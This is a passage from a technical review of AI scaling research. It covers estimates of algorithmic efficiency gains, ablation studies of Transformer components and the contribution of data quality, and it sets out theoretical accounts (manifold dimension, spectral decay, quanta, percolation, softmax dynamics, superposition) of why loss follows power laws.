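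Several estimates cluster around a factor of three or four per year. Ho doubts that this is a coincidence, since the approaches differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it is a coincidence, because the estimates measure different things; one measures the cost of running a model rather than training it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the shortage of long-lived benchmarks by combining 38 of them. They gave each of 179 models a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 published results. They then assumed that

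capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of everything else. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, since Meta trained each family with one set of methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a given capability was therefore falling about sixfold a year.

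This estimate is also very uncertain, mainly because of k. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. The same numbers give a rough division of recent progress. The best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year in total, so better methods and data supplied just over half of that and compute supplied the rest. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress, as an informal guess. Ho and colleagues warn that their equation treats k as fixed, which assumes that a new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. They did not have enough data to test this assumption.

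### Removing one innovation at a time

An experiment can separate the effect of new methods from that of compute because the researcher controls both. Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters built from today's standard parts. They replaced one part at a time with its older equivalent, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

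| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each layer's operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent on small batches | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU activation | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

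Several of these methods appeared in the case histories above, and none of them as much as doubled efficiency.

If the gains were independent, the combined gain would be their product, but it is also smaller than that. Including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, the product is 21.7. When the team compared a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM directly, the gain was 7.9. For the changes made after the Transformer's invention, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The team's explanation is that the parts of a modern network suit one another, so removing one does more damage than its absence did in the older design. The size of the shortfall depends on the method. These measured gains come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training curves give 5.9 for the first comparison and 2.7 for the second, which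 is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

The team could not properly test some innovations on such small models, so they took estimates from other studies. Mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might save a factor of 2. Better data might save a factor of 3, and better tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, about 1.6. Even with these estimates included, the total gain at small scale stays below a factor of 100. The estimate from the statistical fit, 22,000, is nearly 300 times larger.

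### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues propose that the gap arises because some innovations save much more compute in large models than in small ones. They trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes to see whether they have different scaling exponents. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can directly access every earlier token in its input.

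The reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTMs and −0.093 for the Transformers. At these rates, halving it takes about 31,000 times the compute for an LSTM (2^(1/0.067)) and about 1,700 times for a Transformer (2^(1/0.093)). The Transformer's gain is the compute an LSTM needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a Transformer needs. Setting the two power laws equal shows that this gain grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolated to the compute that developers were using in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, it was about 77.

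None of the later improvements had this effect. A Transformer with older versions of four of its parts had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. The choice between ordinary gradient descent and AdamW also made little difference to the exponent.

The team found one other scale-dependent change, the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to the Chinchilla rule. Assuming the Chinchilla equation is correct, they calculated how much less compute a model sized by the Chinchilla rule would need to match the loss of one sized by Kaplan's. They did not test this by training models. The calculated gain is almost nothing at 10^19 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. Kaplan's rule came from small models, where it does little harm, and gets worse as models grow. These figures use the equation's original constants. With the corrected constants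 from the replication described earlier, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations is a little over twofold. It is also unclear how many developers followed either rule closely.

The team reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the amount of compute that the trend for notable models implies for 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
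|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Using the corrected Chinchilla constants would move some credit from the second row to the first without changing their sum, because the fitted curves determine the overall gain from the LSTM to a well-balanced Transformer.

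The reconstruction's total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 from the statistical fit. But if Whitfill's correction lowers the 22,000 to about 2,200, the reconstruction is slightly too large, and there is no shortfall left to explain. With errors this large, we can conclude only that the two approaches no longer contradict each other.

The reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the models the team trained. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. At the team's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, the biggest run used about 2 × 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figures assume about 65,000 times as many. Over that range, small errors in the exponents can greatly change the total. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.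 Keeping the coefficients fixed instead gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. In all of these cases, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. An earlier version of the results, which Ho discusses in the Epoch AI essay, gave a total of more than 20,000 at 10^23 operations.

Tuning could also matter, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. Other evidence on whether architecture affects the exponent is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, but Gundlach and colleagues cite several papers that found little change in exponents across architectures and optimizers.

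If the gains from new methods depend on how much compute is used, the usual way of describing progress is misleading. Suppose that developers invent nothing and train mixture-of-experts Transformers on compute budgets that grow fourfold a year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's lead widens with compute, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. A trend of this kind would stop if compute budgets stopped growing, which matters for estimates of how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

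### Better data

Another explanation for the rapid progress is that most of it came from better training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, noting that forecasters call whatever progress remains after subtracting compute "algorithmic progress". That remainder includes any gains from better training text.

Ho argues that new algorithms alone seem insufficient to explain the gains in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. The data changed much more. Early developers used web text with little filtering, while today's developers process it heavily and add synthetic text, written by other models, for the tasks they care about. They also use distillation, in which a small model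 learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, which imitated BERT, kept 97% of its abilities while using 3% of its training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so it overstates the field's overall saving in compute. Ho is not fully convinced by the data explanation either, because some studies leave out distilled models and still find very fast progress.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains from newer data with the gains from newer training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for training a model and a public collection of text, then used the recipes to train models on different collections. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 collection was web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had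 trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7.

Patel and Han concluded that the gains from data and recipe are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect predicted the benchmark scores well. In terms of compute, however, the gains overlapped a good deal. They put the joint improvement at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same kind of shortfall when they combined several changes to the network.

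The experiment may favour data. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity and is harmed more by poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The Pile, a later and much more varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Different text would have done better on a programming test. Their compute budgets were up to about fifty times larger than those in the LSTM experiments but still tiny by current standards, so the experiment would show little of the benefit of an innovation whose gain grows with compute. Their model recipes also start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. The results are therefore compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who did no experiments on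 data. The largest change in architecture came before 2019, and better text may have been the main source of efficiency after that.

### Progress since 2023

Most of these measurements cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now train models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ho notes that existing estimates do not fully capture gains from this later stage because little information about it is public. Ho's best guess, counting all stages, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. One comparison in the essay gives a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year, based on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3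 and does much better on the MMLU exam.

Developers have better information about their own models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote there that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to the discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, though the largest models may have used more.

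Kaplan's comparison of losses and abilities supports the claim. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index developed from the Rosetta Stone method. Better text prediction cannot explain the difference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on OpenAI's data, concludes that from 2023 to late 2025 nearly all of the company's progress came from the stages after pretraining, apart from one larger model. It adds that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

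Kaplan can see the private numbers, which makes this statement stronger evidence about the past few years than any outside fit. But outsiders cannot check how much of the growth came from each of new algorithms, better data and more compute spent on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's statement does not contradict the earlier estimates, in which compute contributed more than everything else combined, because those cover 2012 to 2023. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar but more cautious point on the same day, which IT之家 also reported. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, not only to more compute, and said that compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

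### Whether the largest gains came from theory

A compute-equivalent gain doesn't show whether a method began with a theorem or a guess, so we have to look at the method's history. The two largest gains in the reconstruction came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and both methods came out of experiments. The makers of the 2025 text collection chose their data by testing which text improves a model. These histories favour the view that progress has been mainly empirical much more clearly than the mixed list of methods in the previous section does.

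The measure also somewhat understates theory's contribution, because it counts only the compute in a model's own training run. Maximal update parameterization, the clearest success for theory so far, saves compute in the tuning before that run, so its main benefit would not appear in any of the tables above. The same applies to methods that keep very large training runs from failing. Patel and Han suggest that making large budgets usable was the main contribution of research on model design. In the statistical fits, the gains from such work would be counted as gains from compute. And because the Transformer accounts for nearly three quarters of the reconstructed gain up to 2023, any verdict on that period depends heavily on how one classifies that design's origin.

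## Explanations that start from the structure of data

Power laws appear in networks of very different designs, so many theorists look for their origin in the data. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open research problems, lists at least three distinct explanations. The accounts below treat data as points on a smooth surface, as a sum of independent patterns of variation, or as a collection of separate skills. All of them can produce a power law, so the exponents they predict are a better test of them than the power law itself.

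### Cutting a surface into smaller pieces

Data usually vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels, but if only the cup's angle changes, one number describes each picture. The possible pictures form a curve in a million-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a curve, or a smooth surface of any higher dimension, a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

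Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived a parameter exponent from this dimension. Suppose a network must learn a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. It cuts the cube into small cubes with sides of length s and approximates the function separately in each one. There are 1/s^d small cubes. If each takes a fixed number of parameters, the number of parameters N is proportional to 1/s^d, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d).

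If the network used a constant value in each small cube, its error there would be proportional to s. With a sloping plane instead of a constant, the error is proportional to s². Squaring the error to get the loss gives

loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The sloping planes are realistic because networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, compute functions made of flat pieces. The loss used for language models gives the same exponent because a small error in the predicted probabilities raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error.

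With d = 8 the exponent is 0.5, so quadrupling the parameters halves the reducible loss. With d = 40 the exponent is 0.1, so halving the loss takes about 1,000 times the parameters. The derivation also offers a reason why scaling continues over a wide range. In 40 dimensions, a network has to grow about a trillionfold to halve the width of its pieces.

The derivation assumes unlimited data, training that finds the best available approximation, and a function that is smooth but has no special structure. Simpler structure allows the loss to fall faster, so 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan tested this with the sum of a function of three inputs and another of six. The data have nine dimensions in all, but separate parts of the network can learn the two functions, so the harder one should determine the exponent. The measured exponent was close to the value for six dimensions.

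### Implied and measured dimensions

The account would be circular if the only evidence for d were the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan therefore measured d separately, using the distances between data points and their nearest neighbours. In a space of dimension d, the chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest is 2^(−d), which is one in four in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten. They applied this method to the values in a trained network's last hidden layer, because the relevant manifold contains only the features that the task requires.

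In their cleanest experiments, a teacher network with random weights and between 2 and 19 inputs generated unlimited data, and student networks of various sizes learned to imitate it. In every case, the measured dimension d was close to 4 divided by the exponent. When they raised the error to a power p instead of squaring it, the exponent became about 2p/d, as the derivation implies. A simple classifier for CIFAR-10 images also agreed well, but the power laws on three other image collections were less clear.

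Language models fit the theory less well. The parameter exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan's 2020 scaling study implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension in a small GPT-2 model was above 90. This is consistent with the theory's lower limit, but 90 dimensions would predict an exponent of only 0.044. The measurement becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions and is usually too low, so the true gap may be wider. Data from a single passage of 1,024 tokens gave a dimension of about 7, which suggests that no single number describes the manifold of text.

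The corrected Chinchilla fit makes the mismatch worse. Its parameter exponent for the reducible loss is 0.35, which implies a dimension of about 11. That exponent is eight times the predicted minimum, which is consistent with the account, but the minimum is too loose a bound to predict a language model's exponent.

Some researchers use the formula in reverse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fitted a data exponent of 0.54 for a family of chemistry models and inferred a dimension of at least 7.4. Such inferences assume the theory is correct, so they add no evidence for it.

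The manifold account also implies that a network's architecture affects the exponent only by changing the dimension of the manifold it finds. Sharma and Kaplan cited Kaplan's finding that LSTMs and Transformers scale similarly, but Gundlach's team later found a larger exponent for Transformers. That result could still fit the account if Transformers represent text in fewer dimensions than LSTMs do, which researchers could check by measuring the dimension in both.

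### Four scaling regimes

The same geometry applies to data. As a training set grows, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses this to derive a data exponent that is also about 4/d. The paper calls such scaling resolution-limited, because the scarce resource limits how finely the network can resolve the manifold.

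A different rule applies to a resource that is already plentiful. If a developer trains a small network on more and more data, its loss soon approaches the lowest it can reach at its size. The remaining gap arises because the training set is a random sample. It shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of examples, as does the variance of an average over D random examples. Similarly, when a very wide network trains on a few examples, its loss approaches that of an infinitely wide network, with a gap proportional to 1/width. Bahri and colleagues called this variance-limited scaling.

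| What grows | What is scarce | Kind of scaling | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data, about 4/d |
| Parameters | Parameters | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data, about 4/d |
| Data | Parameters | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width | Data | Variance-limited | 1 |

In the two variance-limited cases, the loss approaches a plateau set by the scarce resource. The team tested these cases by training networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger data sets, and very wide networks on about 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for every combination of architecture and data they tried. In the resolution-limited cases, student networks imitating a teacher followed the 4/d rule, but the team called the relationship "less clear" on standard image collections.

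They also tested how changes to the data affect the data exponent. Merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories had no visible effect, but adding noise to the images changed the exponent a lot. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on how the network has to classify them.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two kinds of scaling occur together. In the linear models it analyses, the scarce resource always has an exponent that depends on the data, while the plentiful one has an exponent of 1. In the Chinchilla equation, by contrast, the data penalty for a model of fixed size keeps shrinking with an exponent of 0.37, however much data there is. One possible reason for this difference is that the argument for an exponent of 1 applies to networks trained until they stop improving. Language models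 in scaling studies typically see each token about once, so more data also means more training steps.

### Learning the strongest patterns first

The spectral account replaces the network with linear regression on fixed features, which mathematicians can solve exactly. A feature is any number computed from the input. The prediction is a weighted sum of features, and training adjusts only those weights. In a random-feature model, the features come from a layer whose weights are random and never change. Kernel regression is the equivalent with unlimited features, and infinitely wide networks behave like it under the usual scaling.

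Features overlap, so theorists first combine them into uncorrelated directions and rank these by how much the data vary along each one. The variance along the k-th direction is its eigenvalue, and the full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Suppose that the eigenvalues fall as k^−(1+a). To a good approximation, regression with n examples can learn the first n directions and nothing about the rest. If the correct answer depends on all directions with random weights of similar size, the loss is proportional to the variance in the unlearned tail:

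sum of k^−(1+a) over all k above n ≈ n^(−a)/a

For a = 0.5, the tail sums to about 0.2 when n is 100 and 0.02 when n is 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in n cuts the loss tenfold. The approximation is most accurate when the spectrum falls steeply, but Bahri and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to obtain the same exponent for other spectra. The result also holds when n is the number of features instead of the number of examples, so the parameter exponent and the data exponent should both equal a.

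This account is closely linked to the manifold account. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If it has t continuous derivatives on a manifold of dimension d, its eigenvalues provably fall at least as fast as k^−(1+t/d). If they fall no faster than that, a equals t/d, and the exponent is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

### A solvable model and the end of scaling

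In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) examined the spectra of small colour images, with 3,072 numbers each, and of Wikipedia text that GPT-2 had turned into lists of 768 numbers. From about the tenth eigenvalue on, both spectra followed an approximate power law, with no gap separating informative directions from noise. Passing the images through a random ReLU layer extended the power law past the 3,072nd eigenvalue. A linear layer could not do this, because it only recombines the numbers already there.

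They then built an artificial version. Each example starts as M hidden numbers whose variances follow a power law, and the correct answer depends on all of them. The learner sees only N random combinations of these numbers, for T examples. With a well-chosen penalty on large weights, and with N and T below M, the loss is approximately proportional to

(1/N + 1/T)^a − 1/M^a

The loss depends mainly on the smaller of N and T. If a = 0.5, M is very large, and N and T are both 1,000, then multiplying the number of examples by 1,000 lowers the loss by only 29%, while multiplying both N and T by 10 lowers it by 68%. It is best to increase features and examples in equal proportion. This resembles the Chinchilla rule, though Maloney and colleagues caution that their result concerns linear models.

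In this model, the power law stops when both N and T exceed M, because the learner has run out of hidden directions to discover. Without noise, the loss drops abruptly to zero. If the training answers contain independent random errors, the loss falls as 1/T instead. That is faster than the earlier rate if the exponent is below 1, as it is in every language-model fit discussed so far. The authors doubt that independent errors describe text well, and they left it to experimenters to find out how large M is for language.

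The manifold dimension can be small even when M is very large. In the simulations, the dimension measured from neighbour distances was inversely proportional to a and did not depend on M.

The model also lacks some structure that real data have, as Maloney and colleagues found when they treated its artificial data as raw input and added a random ReLU layer. The loss stopped improving once there were more examples than numbers in each input. With images of handwritten digits, it kept improving past that point. The ReLU layer lengthened the power law in both spectra, but the additional features helped to predict the answer only for the real images.

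The model's features are also random, whereas a real network learns its own. The paper suggests that learned features are probably not essential to scaling laws, since the model shows both the power law and the plateau without them. But Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones. Both can be true if a power law needs no feature learning but its exponent, which is harder to explain, depends on it.

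### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a small skill such as continuing a numbered list. They assumed that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that text requires the k-th quantum with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). Marcus Hutter had analysed a similar model in 2021, in which a single example is enough to learn a feature.

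Suppose each example depends on one quantum, and lacking it always adds the same amount to the loss. A network with the first n quanta then has a reducible loss proportional to the total frequency of the remaining quanta. That total is the same tail sum as in the spectral account, so the reducible loss falls as n^(−a). If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the parameter exponent is a.

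The data exponent is different, because most new examples only repeat common skills. Suppose that learning a quantum takes some minimum number of examples, m. A training set of D examples contains about D × n^−(1+a) cases of the n-th quantum. Setting that equal to m shows that the last quantum learned has a rank n proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). Substituting this into n^(−a) gives

loss ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

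For a = 0.5, the parameter exponent is 0.5 and the data exponent is 1/3. With 100 times the parameters, the network learns 100 times as many quanta and the reducible loss falls tenfold. With 100 times the data, it learns about 22 times as many and the loss falls by a factor of 4.6.

The team tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The network learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The theory was less accurate about the exponents. For a = 0.4, it predicts that loss falls with training steps with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. The network learned rare subtasks faster, relative to common ones, than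 the theory assumes.

Evidence from language models is weaker. Across six Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083, which implies that the frequencies of quanta fall with an exponent of 1.083. To find quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar loss gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing number sequences. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is consistent with any parameter exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.35. The same method gave about 1.1 on the artificial task, where the true exponent was 1.4.

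"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes the all-or-nothing assumption as its riskiest. The loss on most individual tokens improved gradually as the models grew. This is consistent with the assumption if a typical token depends on many quanta, but the paper acknowledges that a theory of smooth improvement might be simpler. It also treats quanta as independent, although some skills presumably build on others.

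### What the Chinchilla exponents favour

The quanta account predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, while the manifold and spectral accounts predict that they are equal. The accounts can therefore be compared without knowing the dimension of the data or the frequencies of any skills. The table shows the data exponent predicted from the parameter exponent in each version of the Chinchilla fit.

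| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameter exponent | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent if the two are equal | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent according to the quanta account | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Fitted data exponent | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Michaud and colleagues noted in 2023 that the Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their quanta prediction than to being equal. That was true of the published values, but the replication a year later corrected them. The corrected exponents have errors of about 0.02 each, so they are compatible with being equal and far from the quanta prediction. This evidence comes from one set of training runs, and Michaud and colleagues found the exponents from other studies too messy to settle the question.

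### Attempts to unify the accounts

The spectral and quanta accounts both assume a power law in the data. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, objected that they do not explain why data from such different fields would follow one. He tried to derive the power law from percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters.

Brill pictures all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both, and each link exists with some probability. When that probability is low, the points form many small, separate clusters, which correspond to quanta. Above a critical value, one giant cluster dominates, and learning it is similar to what the manifold account describes. Real data sets may lie near the critical value because people choose problems that a model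 can learn. With too few links, nothing generalizes, and with too many, the answer depends on many inputs at once.

In six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s at the critical value falls as s^(−5/2). Brill concludes from this that the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2), which makes a equal to 1. This step is questionable because it ranks clusters by the share of points that lie in larger clusters. Ranking them by the number of larger clusters gives sizes proportional to k^(−2/3), whose sum is infinite. Brill's simulations grew each cluster outward from a starting point, which builds in the same weighting by size, so their good agreement with the predicted curves does not settle whether the step is valid. The simulations also used a nearest-neighbour method instead of neural networks.

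If a is 1, the data exponent should be 1/2, but the corrected Chinchilla value is 0.37. Brill takes the difference as a sign that language models could still learn more efficiently from data. This makes the theory hard to refute, because any shortfall can be interpreted as room for improvement. The parameter exponent depends on how many independent adjustments a network can make. It is 1 if that number grows in proportion to the parameter count, and about 0.39 if it grows with the network's width. Only the second value is close to the fitted 0.35, and nobody has established which assumption is right.

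Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, still assume the power law and try to unify the effects of parameters, data and training time. They assume that a network has learned every pattern up to some rank, the frontier, and almost none beyond it. The reducible loss then falls as the frontier to the power −a, and it remains to work out how far each resource moves the frontier.

| Resource | Frontier is proportional to | Exponent of the loss | Value for a = 0.5 |
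|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | N^γ | γa | 0.50 if γ = 1 |
| Data D | D^(1/(1+a)) | a/(1+a) | 0.33 |
| Training steps S | S^(1/((1+a)β)) | a/((1+a)β) | 0.17 if β = 2 |

Here γ, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how efficiently a network turns additional parameters into learned patterns, and β describes how strongly training favours common patterns over rare ones. For deep networks without activation functions, the team derived that β is at least 2. In experiments on an artificial task with 1,000 tokens, γ was 0.53, β was 2.03, and the data exponents matched the formula.

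The factor γ allows the quanta account to match the Chinchilla results. If a is 0.59 and γ is 0.60, the formulas give the corrected exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. This agreement does not test the account, because the two values were chosen to fit the two exponents. A test would require measuring a or γ separately in language models.

Zou and colleagues also try to explain why Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's disagree. They assume that the total loss depends on whichever resource limits it most. A developer with abundant data should then balance model size against training steps, which gives a rule like Kaplan's, while one with limited data should balance model size against data, which gives Chinchilla's. However, Pearce and Song had already traced most of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters, so the theory may explain a difference that was largely an artifact of the counting.

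### A power law in, a power law out

Maloney and colleagues sum up their result as "power-law in, power-law out". Apart from the manifold account and Brill's percolation model, these theories all assume a power law in the data and show how it becomes a power law in the loss. This is still progress, because researchers can measure the statistics of data without training a large model. Some have since predicted an exponent from measured statistics of text, while others have found power laws in models trained on data that contain none (both discussed with the experiments below).

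Most of the exact solutions also require features to stay fixed during training, but language models learn their features. Accounts that allow for this, such as the manifold and quanta accounts, explain little about how training finds those features. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how theories of this kind carry over to language models. Other theorists start from the network itself, including how it stores more features than it has dimensions.

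Even with fixed features, the scaling exponent depends on the training algorithm as well as the data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), which analyses how a power-law spectrum changes as it passes through random layers, notes that some training algorithms designed for such spectra provably achieve better scaling exponents. A developer who knew a data set's spectrum could therefore plausibly improve the exponent by changing how the model trains, without changing the data.

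## Explanations that start from the network and its training

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue for the hypothesis that general properties of the network and its training fix the exponents for today's language models, while the data change only the coefficients. If the structure of the data set the exponents instead, different data should give different exponents. The word "universality" comes from physics, where very different materials share the same exponents near a phase transition. The hypothesis combines three earlier papers by Liu, Gore and colleagues on training time, width and depth.

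### Why training slows down

The last step of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's therefore gets about 2.7 times the probability. In many contexts only a few tokens are plausible, so the correct distribution is peaked, and the model needs large differences between scores to match it.

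Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, showed that this makes training slow down as a power law. Suppose a model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to spread their scores further apart. Let β be the spread (the standard deviation of the scores). Most of the remaining loss comes from contexts where the two best tokens have scores within about 1 of each other. As β grows, all the gaps widen in proportion, so the share of such near-ties falls as 1/β, and so does the loss. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/β². Gradient descent changes β at a rate proportional to that slope:

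rate of change of β ∝ 1/β²

β³ therefore grows in proportion to training time τ, the sum of the learning rates over all steps. So β grows as τ^(1/3), and this part of the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Halving it takes 8 times the training time, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times.

The derivation holds only in an intermediate range, where the model's predictions are peaked, but much less peaked than the correct distributions. The team tested it on a one-layer network trained to imitate another with random weights and 128 outputs. When the correct distributions were flat, the loss fell roughly exponentially. When they were peaked, it followed a power law with an exponent close to 1/3, although the inputs contained no power law. The exponent stayed the same when the team added a power law to the inputs, added layers, or switched to classifying handwritten digits.

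Checkpoints of the Pythia language models also gave exponents close to 1/3, but the derivation explains only part of that result. The spread of the scores grew at about the predicted rate at first and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling as before. The team attributes the later progress to changes in the direction of the weights. Their simulations show the same behaviour, but the team has not derived it.

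The intermediate range may also be narrow. The team estimated that matching the unpredictability of text requires a spread of at least 6.87 in a comparable random model. In that model, predictions become peaked at a spread of about 4.55. If 6.87 were the true value, β could grow by only about 50% within the range, which at the predicted rate would correspond to a 3.4-fold increase in training time. A longer power law would require a much larger spread or a different process.

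### More features than dimensions

The width m of a network is the number of values in its hidden state, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. A network represents each feature as a direction in the m-dimensional space of possible hidden states. At most m directions can be perpendicular to one another, but language models appear to store many more than m features, which researchers call superposition. The directions therefore overlap, and each active feature slightly disturbs the others.

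The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m on average, because the m squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. At a width of 1,000, the typical overlap is about 0.03. If the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, it also falls as 1/m.

Liu and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and confirmed it in simulations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that Liu's group then measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models. This is close to 1 but differs from it by more than twice the stated error.

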